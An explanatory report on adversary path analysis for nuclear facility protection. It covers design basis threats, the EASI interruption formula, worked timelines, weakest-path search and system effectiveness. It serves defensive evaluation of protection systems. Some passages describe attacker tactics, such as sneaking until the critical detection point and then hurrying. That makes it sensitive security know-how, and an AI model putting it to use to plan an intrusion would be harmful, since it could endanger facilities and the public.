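# Adversary path analysis in nuclear physical protection: armed intruders, insiders and cyber attacks

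## What must a nuclear protection system do, and against whom is it tested?

Adversary path analysis is a method for judging whether a nuclear facility's defences would stop an attack in time. An analyst lists the steps an intruder would take to reach a target, estimates how long each step lasts and how likely it is to raise an alarm, and compares the time the intruder still needs after an alarm with the time the guards need to arrive. Sandia National Laboratories, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, developed much of the method. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear energy, includes a version in its guidance for member states.

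Adversary path analysis examines a facility's physical protection system, which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect, delay and respond to theft or sabotage. The system includes fences, cameras, badge readers and vault doors, as well as the operators who watch the alarms, the rule that two people must enter a sensitive room together, and the armed force that responds when called. The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) treats these as one integrated system and calls for balance, meaning that adversaries should meet comparably effective measures however they attack.

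### Theft and sabotage

Physical protection guards against theft and sabotage. Theft, which the IAEA calls unauthorized removal, is the taking of nuclear material, above all plutonium or highly enriched uranium that could go into a weapon. Sabotage is a deliberate act against a facility or its material that could release radioactivity. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) explains that sabotage is the central concern at power plants. Plants that process weapons-usable material must also guard against theft.

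*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter of Sandia National Laboratories' international training course, distinguishes sabotage from theft by the path the adversary must complete. A saboteur only has to get from off site to the target, while a thief also has to get back off site. Sabotage has succeeded once the damage is irreversible, and guards who arrive after that can only limit the consequences. Guards can still stop a thief who is leaving with the material. The trip out gives them extra time, though less than the trip in, because the thief can use holes already cut.

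The IAEA grades protection against theft by the type and quantity of material, and protection against sabotage by how severe the radiological consequences would be. Where a theft target and a sabotage target share a room, the stricter of the two requirements applies to the whole room.

### Detection, delay and response

Detection begins when a sensor reacts, when a check at an entrance turns up an unauthorized person or a forbidden object, or when a guard reports something odd. The signal must then reach the central alarm station, the room where operators receive and assess alarms and direct the response. Detection is complete only when an operator there has looked at the video and decided whether the cause is an intruder, a deer or the wind.

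The IAEA, in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, its guidance of July 2025, therefore treats the probability of detection as a product:

probability of detection = probability of sensing × probability of assessment

If a fence sensor reacts to 90 percent of climbers, and operators correctly judge 80 percent of those alarms, the probability of detection is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A perfect sensor would raise that only to 0.80.

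Delay is whatever slows the adversary down. Walls, locks and vault doors provide most of it, and guards can add some. Every barrier gives way eventually, so designers use barriers to give responders time to act.

Sandia's course divides response into interruption and neutralization. Interruption means that the response force arrives before the adversary has finished, in large enough numbers to make the adversary stop and deal with it. Neutralization means that the force then ends the attack, whether the adversaries surrender, flee or die. A force that arrives on time but loses the fight has interrupted the attack without neutralizing it, so analysts usually multiply the two probabilities to get the effectiveness of the whole system.

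An invented site with a fence, a portal (a controlled doorway where staff check people and bags) and a vault shows how the functions depend on one another. An intruder needs three minutes to get over the fence and across the yard, two to force the portal and eight to open the vault. Sabotage then takes one more minute at the target, while theft takes one minute to pick up the material and six to leave the site. The response force arrives six minutes after the first sensor signal, including the time the operator takes to judge the alarm.

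If the only working sensor is inside the vault, it reacts when the vault door opens at minute 13. The intruder completes the sabotage at minute 14, and the guards arrive at minute 19. The barriers delayed the intruder for 13 minutes, more than twice the six minutes the guards needed, but this didn't help because the guards had not yet been called. With a vault door twice as strong, the alarm comes at minute 21, the sabotage is complete at minute 22, and the guards arrive at minute 27, still five minutes late. If the sensor is instead at the portal, it reacts at minute 3, when the intruder starts on the portal door. Even with the original vault door, the guards then arrive at minute 9, five minutes before the intruder would finish.

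The badly placed vault sensor would have been barely enough against a thief, because the guards would arrive one minute before the thief left the site at minute 20.

This is why, as the IAEA's handbook also notes, delay helps the response only if it comes after the adversary is first detected. Sandia calls this requirement timely detection. Real sensors can miss an adversary and real task times vary, so the full calculation uses probabilities instead of this example's fixed minutes.

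The calculations leave out deterrence, which is hard to measure because a facility cannot count the people who decided not to attack. The IAEA recommends bright lights, visible guards and random patrols, which may persuade an adversary to go elsewhere, but it acknowledges the difficulty of measuring their deterrent effect and warns operators not to take the absence of attacks as proof of deterrence.

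### The design basis threat

The time it takes to get through a door depends on who is trying to do it. Two people with hand tools and a large trained group with explosives would take different times at every barrier. Any estimate of these times therefore has to specify the adversary. The design basis threat does this. It is the official description of the adversary that a facility's protection must be able to defeat.

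Governments write this description of the adversary. In its 2025 guidance, the IAEA bases it on the state's national security policy, the type of facility, local conditions, and a profile of the adversary's likely motives, capabilities and tactics. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants, writes it for its licensees. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* dates the first version in its regulations to 1979 and describes regular reviews since. In April 2003, the NRC imposed new threat requirements on existing licensees by order. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) proposed to turn those orders into a general rule, with the sabotage threat applying to power reactors and to fuel plants in the highest category for nuclear material. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) made the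 revision final.

The public description of the adversary is in title 10, section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), *Purpose and scope*. It has one list for sabotage and a nearly identical one for theft. Both begin with a determined armed assault, but the attackers may also use stealth, deception or a diversion. They may come as one group through one entry point, or as several groups and lone individuals through many. They have good training, possibly military, are "willing to kill or be killed", and know enough to find the specific equipment they need. They carry automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and may arrive by land or water. The lists include vehicle bombs, on land and on water, as separate items.

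An insider is a person with authorized access who attempts theft or sabotage or helps someone else do so. The rule includes insiders in two ways. The outside attackers may have an inside accomplice, who either passes them information or does something more active, such as letting them in, disabling alarms and communications, or joining the fight. Each list also includes "an internal threat" as a separate item, with no outside attackers. Sandia National Laboratories regarded the insider as a formidable part of every design basis threat, because any employee might be one and employees have some mixture of knowledge, access and authority that lets them bypass parts of the system. In the invented site above, an insider with a vault key removes eight minutes from the timeline.

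The design basis threat lists cyber attack only as "A cyber attack", with no description. The vehicle-bomb items mention possible coordination with an armed assault, but the cyber item does not. Cyber attack was also added late as an explicit item. The 2003 orders already required licensees to address some of its characteristics, and when the commission voted on the final rule, Chairman Klein fully supported naming it in the design basis threat itself (*Chairman Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*).

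The public rule does not specify a number of attackers, a weight of explosive or a level of hacking skill, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps such details out of public view. The IAEA argues generally that keeping information about a protection system secret denies adversaries help in planning. The commission left the cyber requirements of its early orders out of the published regulations for a similar reason, stating in *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* that the information was too sensitive. The reasoning is at least as strong for the threat description, since an adversary who knew how many attackers the guards had prepared for could bring more. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether that number is high enough, and a claim that a site would defeat 95 percent of attacks is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks.

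### From requirements to redesign

Sandia National Laboratories arranges all this into a procedure called the Design and Evaluation Process Outline (DEPO). Analysts first set the system's objectives by characterizing the facility, defining the threat and identifying the targets. Next they design the protection system or, at an existing site, describe the detection, delay and response already in place. Then they analyse how the system would perform against the threat, and if it falls short, they redesign it and repeat the analysis. The IAEA's handbook follows the same three phases and adds a check against any specific measures the national regulator prescribes.

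To characterize a facility, analysts need to know its floor plans, its operating schedule, how nuclear material is moved, which safety rules limit where locks can go, and even what wildlife lives nearby, because animals set off sensors and frustrate operators.

The first phase also requires deciding what counts as a successful attack, which calculation alone cannot settle. That decision is now in dispute in the United States. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule of 26 June, would keep the design basis threat and the duty to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize, but would change the objective for reactors. A plant must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent a release of radioactive material from any source above set dose values. The saboteur's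 path would then end at the release instead of the damage, and a plant could count repairs or emergency measures that its staff complete between the two. A plant would be exempt from most of the reactor security requirements if it could show that no attack within the design basis threat would cause such a release, even if guards and operators did nothing.

The commission argues that the new objective suits reactor designs without a conventional core, and that existing plants would comply by continuing their current practices. Edwin Lyman, a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would tolerate attacks with larger radioactive releases than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. He also reads it as letting owners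 dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police, who may have other calls to answer. The extent of these effects depends on how many owners take up the proposal's voluntary options. Path analysis can test his second objection directly, because for every minute added to the response time, the barriers behind the first sensor must delay intruders by another minute. The commission set 27 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

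Once the requirements are set, the evaluation needs performance data. The IAEA advises facilities to build a library of their own test results, showing how often a sensor reacts, how often operators judge its alarms correctly, and how long a barrier withstands an attack. When a test would be dangerous, too expensive, or would destroy the item being tested, analysts use models and simulations. When they have neither test results nor an efficient way to get them, they ask experts for estimates. Sandia's course supplies typical values for common sensors and barriers but requires site-specific values for any result meant to apply to a real facility.

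Analysts then do calculations for the possible paths and work through detailed attack scenarios, covering outsiders, insiders, and outsiders with inside help. Where the system falls short, Sandia has them compare the cost of each possible upgrade with the improvement it brings. By that comparison, moving one sensor at the invented site above would be better value than buying a second vault door.

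## How is the chance of stopping an intruder in time calculated?

The questions about the invented site had yes-or-no answers because every time in it was fixed. At a real site, fence sensors miss some climbers and the time needed to get through a vault door varies, so analysts estimate how likely the guards are to arrive before the intruder finishes. Sandia's method, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), computes this probability of interruption for one adversary path at a time.

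In *EASI*, Bennett (1977) presented the method as a calculation for a hand-held programmable calculator. Sandia already had computer models that simulated whole attacks with random numbers. Chapman, Bennett and colleagues recall in *Safeguards Methodology Development History* that these models took too long to run for every scenario, so Sandia turned to formulas. In *Research Information Letter No. 23 "EASI" Adversary Sequence Evaluation Model*, Levine (1978) told his Nuclear Regulatory Commission colleagues that Argonne, Oak Ridge, Savannah River, several engineering firms and some power utilities had already used EASI. He recommended it as an "ancillary aid" in writing regulations and evaluating sites.

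Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* records that Sandia later moved the program to the IBM personal computer. Sandia then moved it to an Excel spreadsheet. The mathematics stayed much the same. *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, starts from the same equations as the 1978 calculator manual.

### The inputs

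For one path, the analyst supplies:

- the probability of detection at each sensor or checkpoint
- the probability that an alarm is communicated to the response force
- the mean and standard deviation of the time the adversary needs for each task
- the mean and standard deviation of the response time.

The standard deviation measures how widely times vary around their mean. If getting through a door takes 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, about two thirds of attempts take between 7 and 13 minutes.

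Users of EASI differ on where detection ends and communication begins. The IAEA counts the operator's judgement of an alarm as part of detection, so the communication probability covers only the call to the response force. JAEA (2014), the research review of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, puts the guard's interpretation of the alarm under communication. Either approach works if the analyst counts that judgement exactly once, because counting it twice makes a site look less secure than it is and omitting it makes the site look more secure.

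The probability of detection depends on the sensor, the time operators take to assess an alarm, and the rate of nuisance alarms, according to *PPS Design*, a set of 2025 training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration.

A sensor's position within a task also matters, because the guards can use only the time left after the alarm. The calculator programs placed every sensor at the start of a task. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) represents a camera that detects an intruder halfway across a yard by splitting the crossing into two tasks and placing the camera at the start of the second. The spreadsheet lets the analyst place a sensor at the beginning, middle or end of a task.

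### The formula

Take a path with a single sensor. The guards can interrupt the attack only if the sensor detects the intruder, the alarm reaches them, and they then arrive in time. The first two conditions give the probability of an alarm:

probability of alarm = probability of detection × probability of communication

For the third, let T be the time the intruder still needs when the sensor reacts, and G the time the guards need. They arrive in time if T − G is greater than zero. EASI treats T and G as independent and normally distributed, so that each follows a bell curve. The difference T − G then follows a bell curve as well. Its mean is the mean of T minus the mean of G, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the two variances added together. This gives

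probability of arriving in time = Φ( (mean of T − mean of G) / √(variance of T + variance of G) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the two means are equal, the result is Φ(0), or 0.5. If the guards are ahead on average by one standard deviation of the difference, it is 0.84, and by two, 0.98.

The analyst finds the mean and variance of T by adding the means and variances of all the tasks after the sensor. Adding variances is correct only if the task times are independent. Bennett and Sasser also replaced Φ(x) with the simpler expression e^(1.7x) / (1 + e^(1.7x)), which is never off by more than about 0.01.

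With several sensors, the guards set out at the first alarm that reaches them, and later alarms do not get them there any sooner. EASI therefore sorts attacks by where that first alarm occurs. Write A₁, A₂, A₃ for the probabilities of an alarm at successive sensors, and R₁, R₂, R₃ for the probabilities that guards called at each of them arrive in time. The probability of interruption is

P(I) = A₁R₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂R₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃R₃ + …

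The second term, for example, covers attacks in which the first sensor raises no alarm, the second does, and the guards still arrive in time. Because an attack can have only one first alarm, no attack is counted twice.

Bennett and Sasser worked through an example in which a saboteur crosses a fence and open ground, then breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. A camera over the open ground has a detection probability of 0.3, and the sensor on each door has a detection probability of 0.97. The communication probability is 0.9, and the guards need four minutes. With these inputs, the chance that at least one alarm reaches the guards is about 0.99, but the probability of interruption is only 0.35.

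The first door's sensor is excellent, but it reacts only once the saboteur is through the door, with 3.6 minutes of work left. Guards called then arrive 24 seconds too late on average, so the sensor adds only 0.08 to the probability of interruption. The mediocre camera adds 0.27 because it reacts with 7.6 minutes left. The probability of interruption rose to 0.75 when Bennett and Sasser raised the camera's detection probability to 0.8, and to 0.91 when they instead kept the original camera and cut the guards' response time to two minutes.

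### Sandia's three-layer example

*Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) uses a smaller example with a fence, a portal and a vault. The example was built to study hackers who disable sensors, but its starting case is purely physical. The detection probability and mean task time are 0.3 and 1 minute at the fence, 0.7 and 20 minutes at the portal, and 0.5 and 9 minutes at the vault. Detection happens at the beginning of the fence task and in the middle of the other two. Every standard deviation is 30 percent of its mean, the spreadsheet's default, and every alarm reaches the guards. The adversary succeeds as soon as they reach the target.

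The results below were calculated from those inputs for this report and are not figures that Gordon and Wyss published. Half a task is assumed to have half the mean and half the standard deviation of the full task.

| Place of first alarm | Probability that the first alarm is here | Mean minutes left | In time, 30-minute response | Contribution | In time, 15-minute response | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
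| Fence | 0.300 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.97 | 0.291 |
| Portal | 0.490 | 19 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.75 | 0.366 |
| Vault | 0.105 | 4.5 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| No alarm | 0.105 | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Probability of interruption** | | | | **0.215** | | **0.658** |

The portal row illustrates the calculation. The probability that the first alarm occurs there is 0.49, because the intruder must get past the fence sensor undetected (0.7) and then be detected at the portal (0.7). Half the portal task and the whole vault task remain, which take 10 + 9 = 19 minutes. With a 15-minute response, the guards arrive four minutes before the intruder finishes, on average. The variances are 9 for the rest of the portal task, 7.29 for the vault and 20.25 for the response. Their sum is 36.54, so the standard deviation is about 6.04 minutes. After a first alarm at the portal, the probability that the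 guards arrive in time is therefore Φ(4/6.04), or 0.75.

The three sensors together detect 89.5 percent of intruders, but the site would interrupt only about one attack in five if guards took 30 minutes to arrive, compared with about two in three if they took 15. No detection upgrade can fully make up for the slower response. Even a perfect fence sensor would raise the probability of interruption to only 0.5, because the whole attack and the guards' response both take 30 minutes on average.

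### The critical detection point

A simpler way to see which sensors matter is to find the critical detection point, the last point on a path at which the remaining delay still exceeds the response time. On average, an alarm is timely only if it comes by that point.

If the response takes 15 minutes, the critical detection point in the three-layer example is 14 minutes into the 20-minute portal task, when the intruder has 15 minutes of work left. Detection happens only at sensors, so an analyst can treat the last sensor before that point, in the middle of the portal task, as the critical detection point. The probability of detecting the intruder at or before that sensor is 1 − (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.79.

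If all times were fixed at their means, 0.79 would also be the probability of interruption. EASI gives 0.66 because the times vary, and guards who are only four minutes ahead on average sometimes arrive too late. Using fixed times can also give too low a probability. With a 30-minute response, no point on the path leaves the guards more than 30 minutes, so the fixed-time answer is zero, whereas EASI gives 0.215. The critical detection point is therefore useful for finding where to improve a site, but it is a poor substitute for the full calculation when the margin is small.

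Changing one feature of the example at a time shows what improvements are worth with a 15-minute response:

| Change to the three-layer site | Probability of detection anywhere | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 | 0.66 |
| Vault sensor improved from 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Response cut from 15 to 12 minutes | 0.895 | 0.74 |
| Portal sensor moved to the beginning of its task | 0.895 | 0.76 |
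| Vault task lengthened from 9 to 18 minutes | 0.895 | 0.78 |
| Fence sensor improved from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

A perfect vault sensor would detect every intruder who had got past the other two sensors, but it would barely improve the chance of stopping them in time, because the alarm would almost always come too late for the guards to act on it. Raising the fence sensor's probability of detection by the same 0.5 adds 0.22 to that chance. A site manager who reported only the overall probability of detection would rank these two upgrades in the wrong order.

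Delay is still useful when detection comes early. Here most alarms come before the intruder starts on the vault, so doubling the vault time gives the guards nine more minutes. The improvement is about as large as the one from moving the portal sensor. Doubling the vault time did nothing for the invented site whose only sensor was inside the vault.

### Alarms that fail together

EASI multiplies the chances of missing an intruder at successive sensors. This is correct only if a miss at one sensor doesn't make a miss at the next more likely. But a single problem, such as the failure of a shared power supply, bad weather, or an operator who has stopped trusting the alarms, can cause misses at several sensors.

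In the extreme case for the three-layer example, every intruder who gets past the portal sensor, the best of the three, also gets past the other two. The fence sensor detects 30 percent of intruders and the portal sensor another 40 percent, but the vault sensor detects no one else. The chance of detection anywhere on the path falls from 0.895 to 0.70, and the chance of interruption with a 15-minute response falls from 0.66 to 0.59. The chance of interruption falls less because the vault sensor contributed so little to it before.

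Communication can matter more. EASI applies the communication probability separately at each sensor, so it assumes that a radio that failed on the first alarm has the usual chance of working on the second. In another example by Bennett and Sasser, a thief breaks into a building, takes nuclear material and escapes, passing three detection points on the way in and two on the way out. With a communication probability of 0.9, the calculated probability of interruption is 0.91 for a four-minute response and 0.98 for a two-minute response. If the 10 percent of failures came from one broken link that all the alarms shared, the probability of interruption could not exceed 0.9, however fast the guards were. The faster force would then fail to interrupt at least 10 percent of attacks, rather than the 2 percent calculated.

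That example also counts one camera twice, once as the thief enters and once as the thief leaves, and treats the two 0.3 chances of detection as independent. If the camera missed the thief on the way in because of fog or a bad angle, it may well miss the thief again on the way out. Counting the camera twice makes almost no difference to the result here, because the second chance of detection comes about one minute before the thief escapes. It could matter a good deal on a longer exit route.

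### Intruders who change pace

The bell curve is an approximation. Bennett and Sasser justify it with the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve even if the individual quantities do not. But a path may have few tasks. In the three-layer example, the portal accounts for 20 of the 30 minutes, so the distribution of the total time largely keeps the shape of the portal's distribution. Break-in times may also be lopsided, since a broken tool can add many minutes while good luck saves only a few. Guards' response times may be lopsided too, since a blocked road can delay them, and long delays are dangerous because the guards may arrive too late.

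Task times may also rise and fall together, because a skilled team will probably be quick at every barrier. If all the intruder's times in the three-layer example were perfectly correlated, the result with a 15-minute response would drop slightly, from 0.66 to 0.63. A wider spread in the guards' response time can raise the calculated chance of interruption. In the saboteur example, their mean response time is four minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.16 minutes. Raising the standard deviation to 1.2 minutes, the spreadsheet's usual 30 percent of the mean, increases the result from 0.35 to about 0.50, because guards who were consistently 24 seconds too late at the first door now sometimes arrive in time. An analyst who knows little about a slow response force and enters a large standard deviation can therefore make the site look safer.

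EASI also assumes that the intruder carries out the same tasks at the same pace whether or not an alarm has sounded. A person trying to stay hidden may move slowly, then hurry once the alarm sounds. If the intruder in the three-layer example finishes the remaining tasks in three quarters of the usual time after an alarm, the probability of interruption with a 15-minute response falls from 0.66 to 0.48. That drop is much larger than skewed or correlated task times are likely to cause.

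An analyst can allow for this by estimating detection for the stealthier approach the intruder uses before being discovered, and timing each task as the intruder would perform it afterwards. This assumes the intruder can do both at the right moments. EASI cannot choose the tactics, and because it evaluates one path at a time, it cannot choose the path either. According to Chapman and colleagues, critics objected that even the more elaborate simulations that preceded EASI could not represent complex tactics by attackers or guards, and Sandia went on to build separate models that could.

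### Ranges instead of single values

Levine warned in 1978 that a method this simple leaves the user responsible for making sure the inputs reflect actual conditions. The warning still applies to the spreadsheet, which doesn't show whether an input of 0.7 comes from hundreds of tests or from one expert's guess. If a sensor detects 27 of 30 test intruders, its measured detection rate is 0.9, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate still runs from about 0.73 to 0.98. The IAEA acknowledges that budgets are often too small for a meaningful number of samples, especially for explosives tests and exercises with mock attackers.

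Setiawan's 2018 thesis at Texas A&M University, *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach*, criticized EASI for giving a result with no measure of uncertainty. EASI does include standard deviations for task times, but these describe how much the times vary from one attack to the next, not how wrong the analyst may be about the sensors or the mean times.

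A common remedy is Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws each uncertain input at random from a range of plausible values, calculates the probability of interruption, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of probabilities instead of a single one. JAEA describes how Terao and Suzuki did this for a hypothetical sabotage attack past ten barriers. They derived detection from the strength of a sensor's signal against background noise, used a skewed distribution for human error in communication, and replaced EASI's normal calculation of arrival with one based on the Poisson distribution. They ran 5,000 trials.

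In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design Using a Multi Path*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath ran 100,000 simulations for each case at a hypothetical research institute, with a mean response time of 700 seconds. They gave the adversary five strategies, ranging from random movement to full knowledge of the site, and recalculated the critical detection point for each path. Without insider help, the mean probability of interruption was 0.86 (standard deviation 0.07) for the random strategy and 0.83 (standard deviation 0.06) for an adversary who knew the weakest path.

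They also tried normal, Poisson and uniform distributions for the detection probabilities and found that the choice hardly changed the means. This is to be expected from EASI's formula, because on a fixed path the probability of interruption is linear in each detection probability. If the analyst draws the detection probabilities independently, the average result equals the result calculated from their averages, whatever the shape of the distributions. Replacing single detection values with ranges doesn't correct a biased estimate. If the estimate for the fence sensor is too high, the simulation will centre on the same inflated result as the single-value calculation.

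The spread is still useful for a decision. Suppose a regulator required a probability of interruption of at least 0.80. An estimate of 0.83 would pass, but if the simulated results were roughly normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.06, about three in ten would fall below the requirement. The weight given to that fraction should depend on how the input ranges were chosen, because a narrow range chosen without tests produces a narrow spread of results.

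Uncertainty about response time can be just as important. In the three-layer example, if the true mean response time is somewhere between 12 and 18 minutes, the probability of interruption is somewhere between 0.74 and 0.55. If instead the fence sensor's true detection probability is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of interruption is between 0.57 and 0.75. Such a site could learn about as much from timing its guards' response as from testing its fence sensor.

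The IAEA calls the results of path analysis "simplified estimates" and notes that a simple timeline can make further work unnecessary. If the guards cannot arrive in time even under favourable assumptions, a detailed simulation of the battle adds nothing. EASI is most reliable for identifying such clear failures and for comparing upgrades at the same site. If a result is just above the required value, analysts need to test its inputs.

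## How do analysts find the weakest path, and what does the result leave out?

EASI gives a probability for a path the analyst has already chosen. An adversary who has studied the site will prefer the path where that probability is lowest, so analysts need a list of all the paths and a way to search it. They get the list from an adversary sequence diagram, a map of the areas and barriers between the outside of the site and the target.

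### From site plan to diagram

Sandia National Laboratories teaches analysts to start by dividing the site into areas nested around the target, such as a yard, a building and an inner room. A protection layer separates each area from the next, and the analyst lists its elements, which are all the ways through it, including walls, ducts and helicopter flights as well as gates and doors. The analyst then adds the target, merges elements that have identical detection and delay, drops layers that offer little protection, and gives each remaining element a code for the software.

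A path uses one element from each layer. Sandia's sample facility has six layers with 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 elements, which makes 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out, and any way out can follow any way in, so there are 72 × 72, or 5,184, possible theft paths.

The areas of a real building are not always nested one inside another. In a variant of the sample facility, the innermost enclosure shares a wall with the main part of the building, so an intruder could go through that wall and skip the room in between. The analyst has to draw this shortcut, called a jump, on the diagram, and it adds 18 ways in. The diagram leaves out differences in distance, so analysts use the same average or minimum crossing time for a door beside the gate and a door on the far side of the yard.

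Analysts using Sandia National Laboratories' *PathTrace* instead draw barriers and detection zones over an aerial image or floor plan. The program then finds the quickest, stealthiest and most vulnerable paths, which may differ.

### Searching for the lowest probability

At another invented site, a saboteur must cross a fence, enter a building through the front door or the rear wall, and then get into a vault and damage the target. The saboteur can do each task quietly or fast. If a sensor detects a task, it does so when the task begins.

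| Task | Detection if quiet | Detection if fast | Minutes if quiet | Minutes if fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Front door | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Rear wall | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| Vault and target | 0.7 | 0.95 | 12 | 6 |

Multipath tools like those Sandia teaches use fixed times. For each path, the program finds the critical detection point by adding up the fast times backwards from the target until they exceed the response time. It then combines the quiet detection probabilities up to that point.

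Suppose the guards need eight minutes to respond. On the front route, the saboteur needs six minutes for the vault and seven for the door and vault together, so only an alarm at the fence, which leaves ten minutes, is early enough. The probability of interruption is 0.50. On the rear route, an alarm at the wall leaves nine minutes and is also early enough, so the probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.60. The front route is the weakest path, so the site's overall score is 0.50.

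| Response time | Front route | Rear route | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.94 | 0.88 | Rear |
| 8 minutes | 0.50 | 0.60 | Front |
| 11 minutes | 0 | 0.50 | Front |

The weakest route depends on the guards' response time. If guards can arrive within five minutes, an alarm at any sensor gives them enough time, so the rear wall's poor detection matters most. Slower guards need intruders to be delayed longer after the alarm, and the front door delays them by only one minute.

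Sandia National Laboratories' 2007 course used a program called PANL to teach this search. According to the course, the US Department of Energy used more complicated codes with similar algorithms. Sandia's *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* is another training tool for the same search.

For each element, PANL also reports the lowest probability of interruption among the paths that avoid it, which helps analysts choose upgrades. If the invented site has an eight-minute response and a required probability of 0.80, improving the front door alone cannot be enough, because the rear route would still be at 0.60. Both routes cross the fence, so raising its quiet detection probability from 0.5 to 0.8 brings the front route to 0.80 and the rear route to 0.84.

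### Why the adversary sneaks and then hurries

The search assumes that the adversary uses the best mix of tactics as well as the best route. On the front route with an eight-minute response, a saboteur who does everything fast has a 0.90 chance of being interrupted, because the fence sensor will probably react in time. Doing everything quietly, even after an alarm, raises the chance to 0.94, because the slow work in the vault gives the guards time to arrive. If the saboteur crosses the fence quietly and then hurries, the chance of interruption falls to 0.50.

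Until the critical detection point, an undetected adversary gains nothing by saving time, because the guards have not set out. Guards called after that point would arrive too late, so avoiding detection no longer helps. In another example from Sandia National Laboratories, an attacker passes a fence, a door, a wall and a second door to destroy a pump. The response time is 120 seconds, and the probability of interruption is 0.64. Using a stolen credential at the outer door cuts the task there from 84 seconds to 20 but raises the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.9. The 64 seconds saved do not help the attacker, because time does not matter on that part of the path, and the higher chance of detection raises the probability of interruption to 0.91.

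To use this strategy, an adversary must know the detection probabilities, the delays and the response time. Sandia calls the assumption that the adversary knows them conservative, meaning it should make the site look weaker than it is. At the invented site with an 11-minute response, a saboteur who picked a route at random would face an average interruption probability of 0.25, while one who knew the site would face no chance of interruption.

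The assumption is conservative only for the listed paths and tactics. Sandia warns that PANL cannot find tactics the analyst did not enter or paths through elements missing from the diagram.

### From interruption to system effectiveness

System effectiveness is the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralization. Neutralization here means that guards who arrive in time also win the fight. If the guards at the invented site interrupt half of the attacks on the front route and win 90 percent of the resulting fights, system effectiveness on that route is 0.45.

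Analysts can estimate the probability of neutralization from expert opinion, simple calculations, computer simulations or exercises. The simple model in Sandia's course uses the number of fighters on each side, their weapons and their arrival times. The probability of neutralization limits how much better sensors and barriers can help. If a regulator requires a system effectiveness of 0.80 and the guards win 90 percent of fights, the probability of interruption must be at least 0.89. If the guards win only 70 percent, the system falls short even if they interrupt every attack.

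The formula is correct when both probabilities describe the same attack. But some analyses calculate interruption for a path, take neutralization from a separate crude model, and multiply the two, a method Sandia's course calls "now-discredited." The two models can easily describe different fights. Suppose two guards reach the vault in five minutes and the full team assembles there in eight. The full team wins 90 percent of its fights. An analyst who takes interruption from the first arrivals and neutralization from the full team gets 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.79 for the weakest path. Using the full team for both gives 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45.

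The path with the lowest probability of interruption may not have the lowest system effectiveness. If attackers on the rear route had better cover and the guards won only 60 percent of fights there, system effectiveness on that route would be 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the front route's 0.45. An analyst who compared only the probabilities of interruption would then pick the wrong route.

### Scenarios, tabletops and mock attacks

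Analysts turn a path into a scenario to estimate how effective the system is against one consistent attack. The path lists the barriers and the tactic used at each. The scenario adds what every attacker is doing at each moment, who waits for whom, and how much equipment they bring and how they carry it. It can also include a diversion, an attack on part of the guard force, or help from an insider. Building a scenario requires security plans and procedures, which may not exist early in a design, whereas path analysis needs much less detail.

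Analysts usually get scenarios from experts or build them by adding detail to the weakest paths. The attackers' abilities must stay within the design basis threat, and the plan must carry them through the whole mission, not just past one sensor.

The number of scenarios grows quickly. Tsvetkov (2024), in *An Innovative Approach for Vulnerability Assessment of a Nuclear Facility's Physical Protection*, gives an example with 80 cases: one to four intruders, violent or nonviolent, aiming at theft or sabotage, along any of five paths. He proposes simulating the intruders' and responders' times for each case, using a network that shows which tasks can happen at the same time. Extra intruders can share the work and finish sooner, but they may have to queue in a narrow passage. EASI treats the tasks as a single sequence, so it leaves out both effects unless the analyst includes them in the task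 times.

In a tabletop exercise, operators, security managers, responders and analysts work through a scenario on a map or model of the site. The exercise can reveal that two parts of a plan depend on the same guard, or that nobody has the authority to give an order. The result is the participants' judgement, so it depends on who takes part.

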